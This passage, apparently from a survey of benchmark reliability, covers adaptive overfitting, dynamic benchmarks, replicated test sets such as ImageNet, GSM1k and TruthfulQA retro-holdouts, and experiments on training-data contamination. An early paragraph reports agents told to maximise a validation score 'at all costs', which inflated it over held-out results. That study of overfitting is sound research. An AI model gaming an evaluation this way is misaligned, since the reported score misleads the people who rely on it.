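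Agents also did as well or better when the only feedback was whether a submission had beaten the previous best. With 50 submissions, seven improvements and 5,000 validation items, limiting feedback this way gives a guaranteed margin of 4.7 points for the final model, much tighter than the original Ladder's.

To show how the explanation could have failed, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out result, and the advantage disappeared when a fresh agent rebuilt the model from a short prompt. However, the datasets include famous ones such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Claude has probably read about methods that people tuned on them for years, so a short prompt may draw on a great deal of earlier tuning.

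This theory warns against tuning a model's settings directly on the test set, which *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes as common practice.

### Dynamic benchmarks

If reuse is the problem, collecting new items after each round of models seems an obvious solution. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analyse a version in which people look for items that the current model gets wrong, roughly as on the platform Dynabench. Let D be the distribution of all cases that matter. In each round:

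1. Developers train a model hₜ whose error on the current data Dₜ is at most ε.
2. Annotators find the cases in D that hₜ gets wrong.
3. The organiser mixes these with the original data and all earlier error cases to form Dₜ₊₁.

The organiser finally combines the models by majority vote and wants the vote's error on D to be far below ε. If ε were zero, no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake, so at most one of three models could be wrong on any case and the vote would always be right.

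With a positive ε, three rounds reduce the error to order ε². In the simple case where the original data already follow D and the mixtures are equal, the first model is wrong on at most a share ε of cases. The second is wrong on at most a share 2ε of the first model's errors, because those errors make up half its data, so both are wrong on at most 2ε² of all cases. The same argument gives 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote fails only when at least two models are wrong, which happens on at most 11ε² of cases, or 0.11% when ε = 1%.

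More rounds may not help. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds and any way of mixing the data, the error stays at order ε² on some problems, because models can forget earlier rounds. After 20 rounds of equal mixing with ε = 5%, each earlier set of errors makes up less than 5% of the data, so a model can fail completely on one of them and still meet its target. This is a worst-case result, but their simulations on two popular datasets suggest that it can also happen in practice. Wrong labels make the problem worse, because a correct model is marked wrong on mislabelled items, and the search for failures then fills the benchmark with them.

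The organiser can reduce the error further by running several of these sequences, combining the models from each, and using the combined models as the rounds of a higher-level sequence. With two levels, the error falls to order ε³. For ε = 1%, ignoring constants, that is one in a million instead of one in ten thousand. But the organiser has to run and coordinate several benchmarks, and Shirali and colleagues think further levels may be impractical.

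The theory is about producing better models, and it measures progress on a fixed D. A real organiser can't access D, only samples that change each round. The model's error on those samples can rise while its error on D falls, so the theory doesn't provide a way to compare scores from different rounds.

### The assumption that test items stay out of training data

The bounds on reuse, Thresholdout and the Ladder assume that developers learn about the test items only through scores. If a model has memorized the answers to all 10,000 questions, it scores 100% on its first submission, and the bound for a single model doesn't apply. Thresholdout would return 100%, and the Ladder would publish it as a new record. Shirali and colleagues avoid the issue by working with whole distributions, where memorizing a finite list of items doesn't help.

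Kaggle withheld the test labels, so its competitions are weak evidence about language models that may have read a benchmark's questions and answers on the web. Allouah and Duchi treat such contamination as a separate problem from adaptive reuse. The theory also compares a score only with the model's accuracy on new items from the same source, so a test set can show no adaptive overfitting and still overestimate how well the model will do when its inputs change. In the Kaggle data, one of the largest gaps came from a split that wasn't random, and Roelofs and colleagues concluded that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than reuse.

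## New test sets built to match old ones

To check whether scores on a public test set are inflated, researchers can build a replicated test set by repeating the procedure that produced the old one, then compare how a group of models scores on each. If a model scores 90% on both, its old score probably wasn't inflated, but a drop to 80% on the new set needs an explanation.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split such a gap into three parts. Let A be a model's accuracy, S the old test set and S′ the new one. D stands for all the items that the old procedure could have produced, and D′ for all those that the new procedure could have produced. Then

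A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The bracketed terms are, in order, how much the old set inflates the score, how much harder the new kind of item is, and how far chance moved the new score. Chance is easy to limit, since with 10,000 new items it accounts for about a point at most. But nobody can observe A(D) or A(D′), so inflation and extra difficulty look the same in a single model's scores. Inflation can come from contamination or adaptive overfitting, and we can't tell which from the gap.

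### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues replicated CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition sets that researchers had been competing on for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, taken from a larger collection and labeled by paid students. Recht and colleagues drew 2,000 new images from the same collection, matching the original search keywords, and two team members labeled them under the original instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered photos uploaded to Flickr in roughly the original period. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then picked out the photos that fit each class, using the original task format, and the team kept 10,000.

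Every model did worse on the new images. The drops were 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Yet the ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, came 64th on both versions of ImageNet. The old and new accuracies, in percent, fell close to a straight line:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

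On CIFAR-10, a model that scored 90% on the old test set would get about 79% on the new images, and one that scored 95% would get about 88%. Five extra points on the old set therefore corresponded to more than eight on the new one. Later models tended to lose the least accuracy. They should have lost the most if years of tuning on the old images had inflated the scores, because their developers had built on the most earlier tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely cause, but acknowledged that they couldn't rule out a form of overfitting that inflates every model's score equally.

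They also took the slope above one to mean that robustness improves as accuracy rises. But their own explanation of the line allows a simpler reading. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ and each model a skill s, and the model gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

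A = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying the inverse normal CDF, Φ⁻¹, to the accuracies therefore puts the old and new results on an exact line. If difficulty is equally spread out in both sets, a harder set lowers every model by the same amount on this converted scale. The published CIFAR-10 figures fit that case well. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and a much weaker one from 85.6% to 73.1%, and both are shifts of about 0.45 on the converted scale. The same increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points when accuracy is near 100%, so the slope of 1.69 doesn't show that newer models handle hard images better. The slope is still evidence against growing adaptive overfitting, which would have made the shift larger for later models.

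Researchers have since used this kind of line as the baseline for effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy under distribution shift beyond what its standard score predicts. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model that might have had this advantage because it was trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input. It fell almost exactly on the same line as the other models.

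To find out why the new ImageNet images were harder to classify, "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" examined each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who accepted it as an example of its class. The study built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr photos, each with ten images per class, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
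|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies in the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random among images with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy varied by about 14 points depending on which correctly labelled photos were chosen. This was roughly the accuracy range across all the convolutional networks (the standard type at the time) that outperformed AlexNet. A replication that used only the easiest photos would have shown no drop. On the matched set, which should have been the fairest comparison, accuracy fell by almost 12 points, even though the new images looked slightly easier than the originals judging by selection frequency, which averaged 0.71 for the originals.

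### Noise in the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of that drop to the matching process. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's selection frequency from about ten workers' votes, so the estimates were rough.

Suppose nine in ten people would accept a clear photo of a goldfish, but only six in ten would accept a blurry one. Suppose also that 80% of ImageNet photos are clear, because its creators had already filtered them, compared with only 20% in the raw Flickr pool. Ten workers judge every photo, and the researchers match ImageNet photos that got eight votes with Flickr photos that got the same number. A clear photo has a 19% chance of getting exactly eight votes, and a blurry one has a 12% chance. So about 86% of the eight-vote photos in ImageNet are clear, but only 29% of those from Flickr are.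 The rest of the Flickr matches are blurry photos that, by chance, got more than the six votes they would get on average.

More workers per image reduce the problem but don't remove it. In an illustrative model by Engstrom and colleagues, matching with n workers per image gives a test set in which a share n/(n + α + β) of the images has the intended mix of difficulties and the rest has the mix of the raw pool. Here α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in that pool. With α = β = 2, the share is 71% for ten workers and 91% for 40.

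The old votes can't reveal the bias, because the researchers had used them to choose the images. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new votes from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the original ImageNet images and 80.7% for the replicated ones. Both figures were higher than before, probably because Engstrom's team screened workers more strictly, but the new images, which had seemed slightly easier than the originals, now seemed clearly harder. The effect also appeared in the first study's own data, where the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points when Engstrom's team repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten.

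They then estimated how models would have done if the true selection frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new images by the fresh votes cut the gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Two corrections for the noise that remained even in 40 votes reduced it further, one to 4.6 points and the other, their main estimate, to 3.6 ± 1.5. In their sample of models, the slope for ImageNet fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09. A slope of one still shows no sign that later models had more inflated scores, but the interval now includes values slightly below one, so the evidence against adaptive overfitting is weaker than it first seemed.

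Even the 3.6 points may be partly an artefact. Some workers accept more images than others regardless of the image, which adds noise that the correction doesn't account for. The original images had also passed two rounds of human judgement, one during ImageNet's creation and one during the replication, while the new images had passed only the second. Engstrom and colleagues expect both effects to make the replicated set harder. Any remaining gap could come from inflation or some other difference between the images, and their data can't separate the two.

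The correction makes the ImageNet result much weaker evidence of poor robustness. Most of the 12-point drop came from the new images being harder, and models can be expected to do worse on harder images. Engstrom and colleagues studied only ImageNet, so the correction does not cover the CIFAR-10 result. In a small experiment, Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the most difficult new CIFAR-10 images as on the most difficult old ones, which suggests that the new set was harder for models but not for humans.

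### GSM1k

For language models, contamination was a more obvious worry than tuning. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write a new test, GSM1k, to match the GSM8K arithmetic problems that OpenAI had published in 2021. The work cost their employer, Scale AI, about $180,000. They matched difficulty as follows:

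1. They estimated the difficulty of each GSM8K problem by counting the calculations in its published solution.
2. They showed a writer three GSM8K problems with, say, four calculations and asked for an original problem that also needed four. The numbers of problems they requested at each level followed the distribution in GSM8K.
3. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and they discarded it if the answers differed. After a further audit, 1,375 of 2,108 problems were left.
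4. The new answers tended to be larger numbers, which language models find harder, so they dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched. This left 1,205.

Two checks compared the new problems with the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. The new set may therefore be slightly easier, though a test with so few people could easily miss a modest difference.

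The last check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which had too little exposure to GSM8K to have learned it. Their scores on the two sets were close, but very weak models can't show that two tests are equally hard for strong ones. GPT-2's largest version solved less than 1% of either set. In the difficulty model of Recht and colleagues, a test 0.2 units harder would lower a score of 50% to 42%, but would lower a score of 1.0% to 0.6%, a drop too small to notice.

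The largest drop was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* put the maximum at 13, and Scale AI's website still gives that figure in its summary of the study. Almost all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. The leading models of 2024 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly did about as well on both sets.

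Each model saw worked examples before each question. In the main experiment there were five, all from GSM8K's training set. In a second experiment there were eight, which came from elsewhere and used a different phrase to introduce the answer. Some of the gaps changed a great deal:

| Model | GSM8K score, main prompt | Change on GSM1k, main prompt | Change on GSM1k, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
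| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Phi-3 medium (128k) | 86.9% | −4.4 | +0.5 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B RL | 18.7% | +3.1 | −6.4 |

DeepSeek-Math is the clearest example of how a single model's gap can mislead. It seemed to do better on the new set than on GSM8K under the main prompt, and much worse under the other one. Its GSM8K score also rose from 18.7% to 76.0% when the prompt changed. The scoring program took the last number in each response, so under the main prompt the model was probably failing mostly on answer format. Chance also typically moves the gap by about two points for a model that scores around 50%. Zhang and colleagues therefore rely more on patterns across whole model families, which were similar under both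 prompts, than on any single model.

The drops in some families are more likely to come from inflated GSM8K scores than from harder new problems. If GSM1k were simply harder, every model should have lost accuracy, as every model did on the new ImageNet images. A 0.2-unit increase in difficulty would have taken GPT-4o from 93% to about 90%, but its accuracy barely fell.

If anything, the comparison may understate the inflation. If GSM1k is easier than GSM8K, that would hide part of it, and GSM1k's answer key probably has fewer errors. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) cite an error rate of 5% for GSM8K in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, while Zhang and colleagues discarded every new problem on which two people disagreed. A model that works out its answers loses points when the key is wrong, so it should score slightly higher on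 the set with fewer errors.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the source of the inflation. They measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test problems, assuming that a model assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the association was weak (a rank correlation of 0.36). The Llemma models assigned very high probabilities but had almost no gap. Their developers had published the training data and found a few GSM8K problems in it, so a few leaked problems don't necessarily inflate a score. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned a relatively low probability. Its score may have been inflated without leaked problems, if its developers trained it on solutions that resembled GSM8K's or chose the final version by its GSM8K score.

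A model that scores as well on the new test as on the old one may still have trained on the old one. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of an inflated score. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. They suggest that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen the old ones. A model that would score 93% without having seen the answers can also gain at most seven points from memorizing them.

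Top models soon scored near the maximum on GSM1k, as they had on the test it copied. Five models scored above 95% on Scale AI's public *Math* leaderboard, the best at 96.6%, and the company retired the leaderboard in January 2025. Scale AI had released only 50 of the questions, but a new test that is as difficult as the old one leaves strong models just as little room to improve. The scoring method also made a large difference. Claude 3 Opus scored 95.2% on the leaderboard, where people graded the responses, but 82.4% in the paper, where a program graded them.

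### Retro-holdouts

*Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) turns the matching checks into a formal requirement. The ideal comparison set would be a holdout, a random part of the original benchmark that its creators had kept secret. Few benchmarks have one, so Haimes and colleagues build a substitute afterwards, called a retro-holdout. They write new items by hand, without language models, and accept the set only if none of four statistical tests finds a significant difference from the original at the 5% level.

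They applied the method to TruthfulQA, a benchmark that checks whether models repeat common false beliefs. They couldn't replicate all of it. Its creators had built one part by discarding questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that model is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the step. Haimes and colleagues therefore replicated only the unfiltered questions in the category of misconceptions. The new set passed all four tests:

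- *Difficulty.* Three models whose training data predated TruthfulQA answered both sets. The differences in their scores were 1.3, 1.2 and 3.3 points, with margins of error of 2.8, 7.4 and 8.0 points.
- *Machine classification.* Haimes and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to recognise which set a question came from. It was right on 53.7% of the questions it had not trained on, against 50% for guessing.
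- *Similarity of meaning.* A program converted each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how alike the questions in each set were. It then reshuffled the questions 10,000 times to see whether chance could explain the difference between the sets.
- *Human judgement.* People saw two old questions and one new one and tried to find the new one. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing.

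Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 models. Some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. They argue that any statistically significant gap "must be explained by some form of evaluation gaming", a term they also use for the presence of test questions in the training data.

That conclusion holds only if the two sets are equally difficult, which the four tests can't establish, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. This rule also wrongly makes a small or noisy comparison more likely to pass than a large and precise one. A better rule would set the largest acceptable difference in advance, say five points, and require the margin of error to exclude anything larger. Of the three older models, only GPT-NeoX-20B would then pass. A gap of 16 points is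 too large to blame on difficulty alone, but Mistral 7B's gap of 8.5 points is close to the widest margin.

The older models are also much weaker than the ones under investigation, as in the GSM1k study. Haimes and colleagues tried to compensate by giving them example questions, a more helpful prompt and several attempts at each answer. Researchers using this method are also expected to revise the new questions until the set passes. If they keep adjusting the set until noisy measurements agree, part of the agreement may be due to luck, a risk similar to the one Engstrom and colleagues found in ImageNet. A final check with people and models not involved in the revisions would reduce that risk.

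GPT-4 did slightly better on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but scored 11 points lower on the new misconceptions than on those from TruthfulQA. The subject matter may explain the difference, since a model that has learned arithmetic can solve a new problem as easily as a leaked one, but knowing the truth about one popular myth is little help with another. The new misconceptions may also have been less well matched to the originals than the math problems were. More direct evidence of memorization is inconclusive. Deng and colleagues had earlier tested whether models could fill in a missing wrong answer from TruthfulQA word for word. Mistral 7B did so most often and GPT-3.5 least often, the reverse of their order by score inflation, though three models are far too few to establish a pattern.

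Parts of the new TruthfulQA set went online at the start of 2024, so Haimes and colleagues vouch for it only when testing models with an earlier training cutoff. Measuring score inflation in newer models would require writing more questions and matching them to the old set again. Islam and colleagues avoid that work by generating questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance, without matching them to an older benchmark. They can replace the questions whenever they like, but without an old set known to be equally difficult, they can't tell from a low score on the new questions how inflated a model's earlier scores were.

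## Experiments on overlap between test and training data

A model that does worse on a replicated test set than on the original may have trained on the original, but the gap alone isn't enough to confirm this. Researchers have looked for more direct evidence by searching training data for test items, examining models for signs of memorization, and adding test items to training data to measure the effect on scores.

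Overlap comes in degrees. Most examples in this table concern a test question that asks for a Python function to flatten a nested list.

| Degree of overlap | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | The training data contains the question and its answer word for word |
| Paraphrase or translation | The training data contains the same question in other words or in French |
| Same task, template or source | The training data contains somebody's own function for flattening lists |
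| Same domain or type of distortion | The test uses blurred photos, and the training data contains other blurred photos |
| Look-up during the test | The training data may contain nothing relevant, but the model finds the answer online |

A model that has trained on an exact copy of a test problem can reproduce the answer from memory. If it has instead trained on similar code, such as many functions for flattening lists, it may have learned to program. Whether that makes the test invalid depends on what the test is supposed to measure.

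### Searching the training data

The simplest search looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. OpenAI used runs of 13 for GPT-3 and strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. A program cuts each test question into overlapping runs and flags the question if any of them occurs in the training data. Developers can then delete the matching training text, or compare the model's scores on flagged and unflagged questions. Meta estimated in its Llama 3 report that contamination might have added up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two tests of common-sense reasoning, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024). *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that such comparisons can mislead, because easy questions tend to be shorter, more formulaic and more likely to recur online. A model might therefore score higher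 on flagged questions even if it hasn't memorized them.

Matching words also misses reworded text. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which paraphrased and translated test questions got past n-gram filters. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on these questions matched far larger models.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such disguised copies in the data behind Olmo 3, a model whose developers published its training data. They call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. They searched as follows:

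1. A program converted the test questions and training texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It covered all the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 GB of text.
2. For each test question, they took candidates from the 0.1% of training texts with the most similar embeddings.
3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and a stronger Gemini model checked the ones it flagged.

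Researchers found duplicates of every question in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No single published filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the 76% a lower bound because they didn't search the whole corpus, but it could be too high, because a problem counts as affected if the judges accept any one of several hundred candidates. In a hand-checked sample, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. At that rate, it would accept at least one of 100 unrelated candidates more than 99% of the time, so the accuracy of the 76% depends on how many of these errors the second judge caught. Only 28.4% of the problems had a duplicate as their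 single closest match.

The MBPP result is more reliable, since about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates. It is also less surprising, because the exercises are so basic that any large collection of Python code will contain most of them.

### Detectors that don't need the training data

Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to infer contamination from the model itself. *Membership inference* tries to tell whether a particular text was in the training data. One common version, Min-K%, needs the probability that the model assigns to each token of a text x₁, x₂, …:

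1. Compute log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) for every token.
2. Keep the k% of tokens with the lowest values, for example the lowest 20%.
3. Average those values, and classify the text as training data if the average is above a threshold.

A text that the model has not trained on usually contains a few words to which the model assigns a very low probability. Training on the text raises the probability of even those words. But a text full of stock phrases also has a high average word probability, whether or not the model trained on it.

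These detectors have done poorly in tests. *CleanScore* cites a 2025 survey that identified eight kinds of assumption behind contamination detectors and tested three of them. Membership inference methods that relied on those three did no better than random guessing on pretraining data. *Excess Separability* proposes a detector that examines a model's internal activations instead. Its signal is too noisy to judge single questions, so it compares the model's accuracy on the quarter of questions with the strongest signs of memorization and the quarter with the weakest. Researchers have to match the two groups by difficulty and use separate questions to fit the detector and measure accuracy. Otherwise, an accuracy gap can appear without contamination.

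The order-permutation test of Oren and colleagues also avoids judging single questions. It uses the fact that a benchmark file often lists its questions in an arbitrary order:

1. Compute the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its published order.
2. Shuffle the questions m times and compute the probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffled versions, c, that are at least as probable as the published order, and calculate p = (c + 1) / (m + 1).

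If the model never trained on the file, the published order is no more likely than any shuffled order to rank first. With 99 shuffles, it ranks first 1% of the time, so a tester who reports contamination only in that case has a false-positive rate of 1%. This guarantee fails if the published order isn't arbitrary, for example because the file sorts questions by difficulty. The test can also miss contamination. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions one by one at random places in the training data, which raised one model's accuracy on them by 54 percentage points, but that model had no published order to learn. A low p-value also doesn't measure how much contamination raised the scores.

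In a *completion probe*, the tester gives a model part of a test item and checks whether it produces the rest word for word, as OpenAI did in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. This requires only ordinary access to the model. The method works best with details that nobody could guess, such as an arbitrary wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. It can't detect that a model learned a paraphrase of the item.

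A *canary string* is a long random code that a benchmark's creators include in its files. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any documents that contain it. If a model can complete the code from its first half, the model almost certainly trained on text that included it. But people who copy the questions to another website may leave out the code, so a model that can't complete it may still have trained on the questions.

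Other methods compare scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares a model's scores on original questions and on paraphrases, and treats an unusual advantage on the originals as a sign of contamination. To calibrate the method, the researchers used 74 versions of Llama 2 whose training was known, most of them trained on leaked test questions. Among 47 public models, they found that contamination raised scores but rarely changed the ranking.

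A stable ranking isn't enough for measuring robustness. If contamination adds ten points to a model's score on the original questions only, its drop on altered questions grows by ten points and the model looks less robust than it is. Comparing scores on original and altered questions also fails if the model trained on paraphrases as well, because the originals then have no special advantage. Leaking only the originals can also raise scores on paraphrases the model never saw, so *CleanScore* leaked only the original wording and measured how much of the benefit carried over to paraphrases.

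### Planting test items in training data

Controlled experiments can measure score inflation directly because the researchers know exactly what they leaked. Bordt and colleagues trained models from scratch on data that included questions and answers from seven benchmarks. They inserted some questions 4 times, some 12 times and some up to 144 times, and left out 10,000 questions for comparison. Each model in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the 2022 "Chinchilla" study recommended for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computing power.

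| Model size (parameters) | Questions left out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of a question added 6 points for the smallest model and 16 for the largest. But the effect shrank when models trained on more new text. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, but had no detectable effect when it trained on 15 times the Chinchilla amount. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions only during an early part of training. After the model then trained on new text totaling five times the Chinchilla amount, even the questions with 144 copies no longer had an advantage. When the model instead trained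 repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, part of the advantage remained.

Similar forgetting occurred in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Inserting four copies of each of four benchmarks partway through training raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. By step t₂, the direct contribution of an update at step t₁ has shrunk to a fraction

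w = (1 − γλ)^(t₂ − t₁)

of its original size, where γ is the learning rate (here constant) and λ is the decay setting. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In experiments on the 124-million-parameter model, forgetting was even faster than this. Bordt and colleagues therefore used the formula for training runs too expensive to repeat, and concluded that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. That estimate assumes a decay setting for Llama 3 and extends a pattern from a far smaller model. It also offers no reassurance about test questions that leaked later in training.

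*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment in another training run and again found considerable forgetting. It also warns that some differences between the groups of questions probably came from the questions themselves rather than from contamination.

Leakage has a different effect on tests that require a written solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 344 million parameters on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Scores hardly changed with ten copies or fewer, but jumped to near the maximum at about 100. Bordt's model of almost the same size, with the same amount of training per parameter, gained 11 points from four copies.

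The answer format probably explains much of this contrast. In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, but to recite a solution, it has to get every token right. If it gets each token right with probability 99%, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Contaminated models did worse on longer solutions, and much worse when Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. With 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of about 40.

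Even a single copy, however, let almost all the models predict the text of the test better than unlimited training on clean data would, according to an extrapolation from the clean models. Contamination can therefore be visible in a model's probabilities before it affects the score.

When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models' scores fell to about zero. A robustness test would have made these models look extremely sensitive to wording, but they failed because they had never learned the mathematics. The experiment can't show how leakage affects models that can already solve many of the problems. The amounts of leaked test data were also extreme, since 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text.

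Test data leaked during fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, can raise scores with far fewer copies. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks. The same model averaged 42.5% when trained on 15,000 clean examples instead, and 61.2% when trained on 1.2 million. The leak raised the average less than the large clean dataset did, but it took only about 1% as many examples. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), deliberate contamination raised scores by under 5 points to over 50, depending on the model and the benchmark. The models' general ability to predict text hardly changed, so a tester who checked only that ability would have missed the contamination.

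Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether semantic duplicates, which are rewritten versions of test questions, have the same effect as exact copies. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark, with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of stories that require several steps of reasoning, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy rose about as much with rewritten versions as with exact copies, and about as much on the other half of the benchmark as on the half used for training. Training on texts that were merely similar had almost no effect. The model had apparently learned to solve this type of problem rather than memorized particular answers.

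Training on exact copies of half of MBPP added 17 points on that half but only 2 on the other, while training on rewritten versions added 9 and 7. Rewritten versions barely helped on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and one rewriting method lowered accuracy by almost 9 points.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains on MuSR "shallow generalization" because they extended to the rest of the benchmark but not to a related one. The evidence that the gains did not extend further is weak. The related benchmark was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, against about 24% for guessing, so a real improvement in reasoning might not have shown. Training on rewritten versions of MBPP tasks also raised the score on the separate HumanEval tasks from 55% to 67%, which looks more like learning to program than shallow generalization.

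The MuSR result is a problem for any method that compares leaked questions with unleaked ones from the same benchmark, because the comparison cannot detect the inflation if leakage raises scores on both equally.

They also tried to reproduce a realistic amount of leakage. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question, and fine-tuned three models on data with that rate of MuSR duplicates. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained on clean data. But the rate comes from basic programming exercises, and their search of the Olmo 3 data had found no MuSR duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

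### Retraining CLIP without the shifted images

Even if none of the test images leaked into the training data, that data may contain the same kind of distribution shift as the test. The test then no longer measures how a model handles unfamiliar images.

Researchers built ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R to differ from ImageNet's photographs by showing the same classes as drawings, paintings and other renditions. CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, did very well on both. But LAION-400M, a dataset collected from the web and used to train an open version of CLIP, contains near-copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contains near-copies of only 0.04%.

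Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether such images explained CLIP's success. They started with 200 million LAION images, after removing duplicates, and added ImageNet's training set. Then they took these steps:

1. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and recorded the similarity.
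2. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that.
3. They trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images.

The remaining LAION images were then no closer to any test image than ImageNet was.

| LAION images removed | Number removed | Accuracy on ImageNet photos | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
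| Those too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Those too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Those too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

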